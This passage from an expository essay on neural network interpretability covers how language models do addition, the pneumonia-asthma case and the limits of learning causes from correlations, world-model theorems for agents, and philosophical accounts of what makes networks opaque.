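The graph describes a substitute for the model, so it provides only a hypothesis about the model itself. The researchers test this hypothesis by intervening in the model, for example by suppressing a group of features to see whether the output changes as expected from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also don't show why the attention layers move information from one place rather than another.

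For 36 + 59, the graph shows parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In another, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the right answer. To check what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

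In the school method, the carried 1 moves the extra ten from the ones column to the tens column. The model doesn't need this step because its rough path adds whole numbers, and the resulting estimate of 92 already includes that ten.

Between the features for the inputs and those for the sum, the graph contains features for particular combinations, such as "6 plus 9". Ameisen and colleagues compare them to entries in a lookup table, and show why the model needs an intermediate stage. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. To recognize every pair that adds up to 5 directly, a feature would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But those two sums together have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too, so the feature would also respond to some pairs that add up to 4 or 6. The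 same limitation kept the bank's single neuron from approving only those applicants with exactly one of two facts in their favour.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs did not affect the final-digit path, and suppressing the final-digit features largely did not affect the rough-size path. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest, so this simple account is incomplete.

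The model also uses the "6 plus 9" feature outside arithmetic problems, so it has evidently learned something more general than a list of answers to arithmetic questions. The feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45, and when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There, the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume, 1959, ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

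Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Yet the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate training text in which people describe the method they learned at school. MYCIN's answers to HOW came from its trace, whereas Haiku produced its answer by predicting more text. This single sum cannot show how often such self-reports are wrong.

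### Rules of thumb or trigonometry?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four openly available models by examining individual neurons. One of their examples is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number, or when the digits form a certain pattern. No single neuron is specific to 158, but together they give it the highest score.

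The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb. The heuristics are soft constraints, like the bank's points for each fact, but the network has thousands of them. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable heuristic, using categories they defined themselves.

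Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy did not collapse partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more heuristics on average than those it got right, but these heuristics gave the right answer less support in total.

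Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition differently. They studied three models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had also examined (GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B). They report that a model represents a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line that tracks its size. On the circle that repeats every 10, all numbers with the same final digit share a position. A circle stretched along a line forms a helix, so they call the pattern a generalized helix.

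In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers together at the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activations for a number with values calculated from their formula, the calculated values preserved most of the information the model needs for addition. They suspect that the model combines the two helices using the cosine identity, as in the small network, but they could not isolate the computation to confirm this.

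The two accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so it can be described as applying a rule of thumb or as reading a position on a circle. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings on Haiku broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics, though rough sizes and final digits would also fit a helix.

Researchers still disagree about whether the models use one procedure for all sums or a collection of partial patterns that covers most of them. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98%. Their errors don't settle the question, because a collection of patterns would leave gaps, but a single procedure running on imprecise numbers would also make mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one method among several, and their formula accounts for less of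 what happens in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare arithmetic, word problems and Python code. Each model used a compact group of heuristic neurons for all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. These neurons are in the later layers, where their activations may already encode the answer, so the result is better evidence that the formats share the final part of the computation than that they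 share all of it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a case where carrying is harder to avoid. The model Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the sum one digit at a time, starting from the left. Each digit therefore depended on the carry from columns to its right, whose digits the model had not yet written. In a shorter example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The school method carries only the whole number, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

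Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with the unrounded value, which they call the carry potential. They propose that the model estimates this value with some error and then rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.02, the model carries 1 instead of 0 and the digit comes out one too high. This would explain why the model's wrong digits are often off by one and cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Simple classifiers could often read the correct digit from activations that led to a wrong one, and the researchers used the classifiers' output to correct many of the errors.

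Qwen3-4B therefore has something like the carry that Haiku seems to lack. The way numbers are represented in a model's input probably matters here. The models in the two earlier studies receive a number like 226 as a single token, so they have no separate digits to add column by column. Both teams expected models that process digits separately to need different methods.

### What "without steps" means

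Neural networks do, literally, have steps. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and later layers depend on what earlier ones have computed. GPT-J must build a sum before it can read it off, and Haiku needs its lookup features before it can represent the sum's final digit. The order comes from the problem instead of the design only in the circuit network, where all the neurons keep updating one another.

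However, each stage contains many partial results. MYCIN could print the rule it was working on because it worked on one rule at a time. At any layer, Haiku is computing the answer's rough size, its final digit and much else simultaneously, and later layers weight and combine these results.

These partial results also need not match the steps people learn. Sometimes they do: when Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents Texas before answering Austin. But the carry potential matches a taught step only loosely, and the sine of a sum has no counterpart in school arithmetic. Someone who knows the school method therefore still has to discover the network's stages by experiment.

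The difference also affects which mistakes are likely. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 but forgets to carry will get 85 instead of 95. A fault in Haiku's final-digit features would be more likely to produce an answer like 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

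## Does a network that learns from correlations reason about causes?

Most decisions that people want explained involve causes. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, expects it to change what happens to the patient. Networks learn from records of what has already happened, so critics infer that networks can learn only correlations. Whether that follows depends on what the records contain and what the network has to do with them.

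### Seeing, intervening and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. At the lowest level, seeing, someone observes one thing and revises what they expect of another. In an example from Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its receipts without knowing why. At the middle level, intervening, someone asks what would happen if they changed something. At the top level, imagining, someone asks a counterfactual question about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

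*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the three levels with medical questions. What does a symptom tell us about the disease? If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

The notation separates the two lower levels. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone makes x hold. For the barometer, P(rain | low needle) is high, but P(rain | do(low needle)) is the usual chance of rain.

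*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, at the level of seeing. Its example of learning by intervention is the multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses between options and gets its data from the results of its own choices rather than from a supplied set of examples.

### A correct prediction and a dangerous rule

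Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 patients for pneumonia. These numbers are invented:

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | intensive | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Asthma | ordinary | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| No asthma | intensive | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| No asthma | ordinary | 1,600 | 176 | 11% |

Of the 200 patients with asthma, 15 died (7.5%), compared with 180 of the 1,800 without it (10%). A model that predicts deaths from patients' histories will learn that asthma goes with a lower risk. That prediction is correct for this hospital. But patients with asthma died more often than patients without it under either kind of care. Their overall death rate was lower only because nearly all of them received intensive care.

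Suppose the hospital uses the model to decide who needs intensive care. It moves the patients with asthma to ordinary care because their predicted risk is low, but that prediction is accurate only if their treatment stays the same. If the 20 who already received ordinary care are typical, 30% of the 200 will die, or 60 instead of 15.

The table also shows why it is hard to measure what a treatment does. Overall, 3.4% of patients in intensive care died, compared with 11.2% in ordinary care. This comparison understates the benefit of intensive care, because almost half of its patients had asthma, against about 1% in ordinary care. Asthma makes death more likely and also makes doctors choose intensive care. A shared cause of this kind is called a confounder.

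If asthma is the only confounder, a formula given in *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) removes the distortion:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the care, y is death and z is whether the patient has asthma. The formula takes the death rate of each group under a given kind of care and weights it by that group's share of all patients, which is 10% for asthma:

P(death | do(intensive)) = 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.023

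P(death | do(ordinary)) = 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.129

If everyone received intensive care, 2.3% would die, compared with 12.9% if everyone received ordinary care. The true benefit is therefore larger than the difference between the raw rates. But this answer depends on the assumption. If doctors gave ordinary care to the asthma patients who looked least ill, the rate of 30% is too low for the others.

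Counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient with asthma who survived in intensive care would have died under ordinary care, are harder still. Suppose a perfect experiment confirmed that 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care and 30% die under ordinary care. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived ordinary care, it saves 25 of every 100 patients, so 25 of the 95 survivors, or 26%, would have died under ordinary care. But if the 5 who die in intensive care would all have survived ordinary care, the figure is 30 of the 95 survivors, or 32%. The experiment could not show which figure is correct, because no patient receives both kinds of care.

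### The pneumonia study

The invented hospital is based on a real project. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, trained on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested on 4,352 others. One was a neural network with eight hidden neurons and about 600 weights. Another was a logistic regression with only ten numbers, which turns a weighted sum like the loan score into a probability.

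The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. About 11% of all the test patients died. Among the 30% or so that each model ranked safest, the death rate was below 1.5%, and the rates for the eight models stayed within one percentage point of one another across the whole range the researchers examined.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the same records to train a program that learns if-then rules. When they set the penalty for labelling a patient low-risk who then died at 30 times the penalty for the opposite mistake, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk. Fifteen of these patients, about 1%, had died.

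However, every patient in these records, in both the training and test sets, had been in hospital, so a high test score could not show that the low-risk patients would be safe at home. Both papers state the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues point out that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, and that such a trial would be unethical.

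Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that patients with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

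The team concluded that if the rule learner had found this pattern, the network had certainly found it too. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they could not find out which other patterns it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, so the network would recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression to use on patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct that by changing the sign of one weight.

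### How much accuracy the readable models cost

Caruana and colleagues write that the network beat logistic regression by a wide margin on one dataset, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 against 0.77, and by about 0.02 on the other. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

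The wide margin matches the results of Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They used records of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and predicted death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care. The models trained on 1,601 of these patients scored as follows on the rest:

| Model | AUC |
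|---|---|
| Network also trained on related tasks, such as length of stay | 0.863 |
| Ordinary network | 0.854 |
| Learned rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

The difference between the best network and the rules is not statistically significant. Logistic regression was significantly worse, although it had reached 0.829 with only 800 training patients. The researchers suggest that it may have got worse with more patients because of how it selected its variables. On this evidence, a readable model could have been nearly as accurate as the best network.

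The apparently simple evaluation in the 2005 study also involves a counterfactual. Doctors following the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of those 394 had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have done at home.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of the 1997 study with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate graph for each patient finding and for a few pairs of findings. It reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its graphs again showed a lower risk for asthma, and also showed one for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The rule learner of the 1990s had found no rule about chest pain. In a later abstract for the science association AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says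 the old network had probably learned that pattern too, without anyone noticing.

Nothing in the asthma rule itself showed that it was misleading. Readers spotted the problem only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn that their own graphs are also based on correlation, and that their clarity makes it tempting to read them causally. Even so, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model, which keeps the rule, a good one for health insurers, who want to know what patients will cost under the care they actually get.

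The asthma rule was also as symbolic as any rule in MYCIN, but it had the same flaw as the network because both came from the same hospital records. Subsymbolic computation made such errors harder to find but did not cause this one.

### What observation cannot settle

The causal hierarchy theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits to Bareinboim and colleagues (2022), shows that the problem is general. Complete information at one level of the ladder almost never answers every question at the next level up. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to intervening, since observed probabilities never determine all the effects of interventions without added assumptions (*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, 2021). There are some exceptions for the step from intervening to imagining, for example in systems where nothing happens by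 chance.

The table of invented patients can illustrate why. A second hospital could have exactly the same numbers even if its intensive care did nothing, provided its doctors were good at recognizing patients who would survive anyway and chose almost only those patients for intensive care. Moving every asthma patient to ordinary care would leave the number of deaths at 15 in this hospital but raise it to 60 in the first. A learner could not work out which hospital it was dealing with from more data of the same kind, because the two would go on producing identical records.

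Despite the theorem, a learner can answer causal questions by combining observations with causal assumptions, as in the calculation that treated asthma as the only confounder. Researchers often justify such assumptions with expert knowledge. A learner can also use data from experiments, which already belong to the second level.

The theorem limits what any learner can conclude from observations alone, including a neural network, a statistician and a program that learns rules. It therefore gives no reason to think that networks are worse at learning about causes than other learners with the same data.

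### Whether text teaches causes

Language models learn from text, which, unlike a hospital database, includes reports of clinical trials, repair manuals, and accounts of what happened when someone pulled the wrong lever. The sentence "patients who were given the drug at random recovered faster" states the result of an intervention. A model that learns to predict such sentences can learn facts about causes without intervening itself, and the causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out. People also learn most of what they know about causes, such as that smoking causes cancer, without running trials themselves.

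Sceptics reply that the models may only repeat these facts. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) cites a 2023 paper that called language models "causal parrots" that recite memorized causal knowledge. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a more formal reason for doubt. Training data contain what happened in each situation, but not what would have happened if someone had changed one condition. A model fitted to such data learns only the factual part of what a causal reasoner would need.

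This second argument is strong for situations that nobody has discussed and weaker for others, because people often write about what would have happened if something had been different. The dispute therefore depends on how networks handle new cases. A network that only repeats its training text could answer that aspirin relieves headaches, but it could not combine several causal facts to work out the effect of a change that no text describes.

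*METER* (2026) tests models on three levels of causal questions about a given passage: which causal relations the passage contains, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened otherwise. People answered 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0% of these correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 93.5% on the easiest level. Models did worse on the harder levels, though the scores of those trained to reason at length fell less.

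The high score on the easiest level is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because the passage states the relations and a reader only has to find them. A model with 32 billion parameters scored barely higher on that level than one with 4 billion (87.26% compared with 87.03%).

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) sets a harder task. A model must write out the long-run consequences of an invented change to the world, which may spread through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second on both measures, but every model scored far below perfect. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these results don't show what the best current systems can do.

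*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* comes closest to separating recall from reasoning. It uses 40 cases of real public policies whose effects researchers have measured. Some of those effects are the opposite of what most people would guess, so repeating the usual opinion gives the wrong answer. The paper concludes that language models can use causal knowledge but fail when they have to override an intuitive expectation. Asking a model to reason in writing may not help, because the reasoning can start from the mistaken intuition. Models scored 92% on an earlier test, but it used common-sense and artificial scenarios, which would not reveal this weakness.

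These failures do not fully support either side. A network that can apply causal knowledge to a new policy is probably doing more than parroting, but it is not a reliable causal reasoner if its success depends on whether the answer sounds plausible. People also find surprising effects harder to accept, so the failures are not evidence of anything peculiar to networks.

### Why a capable agent needs a model of the world

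*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The result holds whatever the agent's design or training method.

Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and n is the most subgoals it can handle in a row. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, it achieves each goal at least 80% as often as that agent would.

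The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with some unknown probability. An observer could give it ten pushes and ask it to make the door open either at most twice or more than twice, with its first action showing which it has chosen. A competent robot picks the likelier alternative. The observer can then vary the cutoff and estimate the probability from where the robot's choice changes, without looking inside the robot.

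If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is wrong by no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.2 if the agent can handle 11 subgoals. The estimate could then be anything from 0 to 0.4, which is not much use. If the agent can handle 1,001 subgoals, the error is at most 0.02. Agents that can carry out long plans must therefore contain accurate models, even if they fail fairly often.

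The researchers also prove that, by contrast, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without containing any information about the probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered probabilities close to the true ones on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

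The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that cannot. A larger limitation is that such a world model need not contain all the causes. Suppose two quantities, such as the temperature and pressure in a tank, always change in the same time step. An agent can predict both after every action and reach its goals without any information about which one drives the other.

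An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), which Richens and colleagues cite, shows that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in the environment itself. A change in a hospital's rules for intensive care is of this type, and the pneumonia models could not have adapted to it.

These theorems weaken the claim that a system trained on correlations cannot contain causal knowledge, because a system that acts competently enough must contain some. But predicting well is not enough for the theorems to apply. The pneumonia network never acted, and its accuracy did not guarantee that it had learned anything about the effects of treatment. The theorems apply to a language model working as an agent only to the extent that it reliably achieves long sequences of goals in the environment in question, which has to be measured.

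### Causes in the world and causes of an output

Whether a model contains knowledge about causes is a different question from whether people know what caused its output. For example, a medical explanation of why a patient survived doesn't explain why the model called the patient low-risk.

People can know why a program gave an output without the program helping them understand the causes behind what it predicts. The program with the learned asthma rule classified the patient as low-risk because the patient had asthma and the rule applied. This fully and accurately explains the output, but the program contained nothing about why such patients survive.

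An agent that meets the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem contains an accurate model of what its actions do. An observer can extract that model from the agent's choices without being able to say how the agent made any of them. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem proves only that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The causes of a network's output are in one respect much easier to study than the causes of a death. Anyone with access to a network can run it twice on the same record, changing only the entry for asthma, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice. If the predicted risk rises when the entry changes from yes to no, the "yes" was lowering the prediction for this patient. This test answers a counterfactual question about the network exactly, with no confounders to adjust for. Researchers also run it on the activations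 inside a network, changing them and observing the effect on the output.

This test could have revealed the asthma pattern in the 1990s network, but only if someone had thought to test asthma. The effect of one entry can also depend on the others, and the 46 findings in the pneumonia records form 1,035 pairs and far more combinations of three or four. The test shows only what changes the prediction, which may differ from what changes the patient's risk. A doctor who told a patient that asthma had lowered their risk score would be right about the score, but the patient might wrongly conclude that it was safe to go home.

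## Which property of a neural network makes it opaque?

Most explainable AI researchers share what Facchini and Termine call a received view, that learned systems are opaque because their inner workings are complex and because they are subsymbolic. Either property can occur without the other, complexity in a tax program with a million rules and subsymbolic processing in a tiny network. Finding out which property makes a network opaque requires a definition of opacity and a way to vary one property at a time.

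### Opaque to whom, and about what

The usual starting point is a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). By this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the process. For example, one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

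The simulations Humphreys had in mind run on explicit rules that people wrote, but they do so many calculations so quickly that nobody can follow them. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water, which would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature. Every number on the tape would have a familiar meaning, such as a molecule's position, so a process can be opaque without being subsymbolic.

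In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues against accounts that trace all opacity to human limitations, holding that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. If that is right, size cannot be the whole explanation, because a model is too big only for someone with limited memory and time.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel separates the opacity of an algorithm from that of the software that implements it and that of its run on particular hardware. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers only the algorithm, and defines two kinds of opacity:

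- **Inference-opacity:** experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general the model gives a particular output for a particular input.
- **Training-opacity:** experts cannot, on inspection, say how in general the training data led to the model's weights.

A doctor explaining a cancer diagnosis can address either question. The doctor can refer to the case at hand ("This patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to past cases the doctor learned from ("Your symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer").

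### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard examines five properties that writers have blamed for the opacity of neural networks. The networks are large, compute with continuous values, are nonlinear, rely on hidden variables with no assigned meaning, and learn incrementally from small batches of examples in a particular order.

Søgaard starts with a small model that experts can read, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing one property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because another property might keep the network opaque.

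A decision tree, one of the readable models, is a set of nested if-else statements. The paper's example tree outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. Naive Bayes, another readable model, records how often each feature occurs in each class and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent. To classify film reviews, it would store how often "wonderful" appears in positive and in negative reviews.

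A decision tree with millions of nested if-else statements would be too large for anyone to follow, so Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. The same applies to a huge Naive Bayes model, even though a reader could consider its words one at a time. If a 100-word review contains eight positive words and four negative ones, "these eight words outweigh those four" is an explanation. With thousands of words on each side, nobody could keep the list in mind, and there may be no shorter list that explains the result. Size does not cause training-opacity, however, because each number in the model is still a frequency that a person can work out from the data.

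Continuous values alone do not make a model opaque. A small naive Bayes model computes with continuous probabilities and is still readable, as is a short decision tree that splits on a person's height and age. Restricting a network's weights to two values would therefore not be enough to make it transparent.

**Nonlinearity.** The tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear, since red counts towards a 1 for cylinders and against it for boxes. No single neuron could compute this, yet the tree is easy to read. Many of the nonlinear functions inside networks are also simple on their own: like an income tax with two bands, they follow one line up to a threshold and another above it. Søgaard chains two functions of roughly this type:

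- If x > 30, then f = 3x + 4. Otherwise f = x.
- If f > 15, then g = 4f + 3. Otherwise g = x.

An x of 10 gives 10, an x of 20 gives 83, and an x of 40 gives 499. With a little work, a reader can reduce the chain to three cases, where the output is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for values above 30. A long chain would be much harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to its length, which is a matter of size.

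**Hidden variables without a given meaning.** Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density, so "mass" is shorthand for a combination of two other variables. Søgaard argues that a hidden neuron is no more mysterious than this, and that a small tree with a test on such a combination is still readable. Mass is a convenient example because it already has a name. But the argument also works for a nameless combination, because the reader of a small model can look up the definition each time. A name becomes important only when the definition is too long to unpack. (Whether a network's neurons do in fact stand for anything is a separate question.)

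**Incremental training.** Suppose the bank's loan score starts with weights of 2 for a steady income and −1 for a missed payment, and is trained on two applicants by the gradient steps described earlier. One applicant, with a steady income and a missed payment, defaulted (target −1). The other, with a steady income and no missed payment, repaid (target 1). The weights end up at 1.48 and −1.40 if the defaulter comes first, and at 1.44 and −1.36 if the repayer does. Naive Bayes would store the same frequencies in either order, because it counts the applicants.

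Training may have adjusted each weight of a real network on millions of examples, in an order that the developers did not record. Søgaard therefore considers order-dependent training sufficient for training-opacity, even in a network with only two weights. Some incremental methods avoid this problem. ID5R, for example, grows the same decision tree whatever the order of the examples.

A network's inference-opacity does not depend on its training history. Although it is very unlikely, a network with random starting weights could be identical to a trained one, and the two would then be equally inference-opaque.

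| Property | A small, readable model that has it | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | None | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Naive Bayes | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The tree for coloured shapes | No | No |
| Hidden variables without a given meaning | A tree that tests a combined variable | No | No |
| Order-dependent training | A single neuron with two weights | No | Yes |

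Even the opacity that comes from training is partly due to size. Developers who save the random starting weights and the order of the data can in principle replay the training, so the remaining obstacle is the length of the record. Søgaard estimates that a summary of how m batches shaped n weights has to cover at least m × n² interactions, which is 10¹⁸ for a million batches and a million weights.

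Networks have most of these properties at once, and a combination might cause opacity where no single property does. Søgaard replies that the literature contains no example of an inference-opaque small model, whatever its variables and however it learned. He proposes, as a bold empirical hypothesis, that no such model exists, but admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

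### Opacity about what a network has learned

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, argues that deep networks are opaque in a further way. Besides asking how training changed the weights, one can ask what the network learned, meaning which patterns in the data account for its success. Boge thinks this problem does not arise for ordinary scientific models, because scientists build them from concepts that describe the thing they are modelling. With a network, scientists give meaning only to the input and output.

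Boge's main example comes from particle physics. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out interesting collisions in simulated data. A deep network that received only basic measurements, such as the momentum of each particle, did better than the other methods. It improved only slightly when the researchers added quantities that physicists derive from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The researchers concluded that the network had discovered this information on its own. They could recognize this because they already knew which quantities mattered, but Boge is concerned about discoveries for which nobody yet has the right concept.

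According to Boge, this opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard replies that it must then differ from inference-opacity, which researchers also attribute to other learning methods, but does not try to say how.

A very small model can show the difference. Suppose a program has learned to keep a collision if E² − p² is close to 15,625, where E is energy and p is momentum. Anyone can apply this rule and explain why it kept a particular collision, so it is not inference-opaque. But only someone who knows that E² − p² is mass squared in physicists' units can tell that the rule detects particles with a mass of 125, the mass of the Higgs boson.

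Boge has therefore identified a real problem that size does not explain. Knowledge about the world is missing, as it was with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, which was perfectly readable but did not include the reason for it. The problem does not seem unique to networks, though, since any learning method that forms its own combinations of variables could produce such a rule.

### Does size hide interaction?

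The philosopher John Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. On this account a linear model remains intelligible however large it gets, while deep networks are neither intelligible nor fathomable.

Søgaard objects that linearity is the wrong criterion. One counterexample is a small Naive Bayes model with an added rule that outputs "confident" if the model's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The result is nonlinear, and so unintelligible by Zerilli's standard, but it is very easy to understand. Søgaard also points out that a network can generally be translated into a decision tree, so if networks are always unintelligible, decision trees must be too.

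The objection works against linearity, but distinguishing between surveying a whole model and inspecting its parts is still useful. In an evenly balanced decision tree with a million endpoints, each input passes through only about 20 tests, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish just over a million cases. Anyone could read the 20 tests behind one decision, even though nobody could survey the whole tree, much as a physician could ask MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion without knowing all 500 of its rules. In an ordinary network with a million weights, most of the weights can affect every output, so there is no such short path to read.

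Translating the network into a tree may not help. Each neuron with a threshold can divide the inputs into two groups, so 40 neurons can create up to about a trillion cases, and the tree may need a separate branch for each.

The number of weights can also make a model look harder to understand than it is. If a network had three inputs, a million weights and no nonlinear functions, its layers would together compute one weighted sum of the inputs, which three weights and a constant would describe completely.

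A network therefore seems to be opaque because a reader has to consider so many of its parts together. Doubling the number of independent weights doubles the time it takes to read them, but doubling the number of interacting yes-or-no facts squares the number of cases. In a network, unlike in the bank's score, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Søgaard acknowledges that such dependencies add to a network's complexity, but interaction between parts is not one of the five properties in the test.

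### How much work an explanation takes

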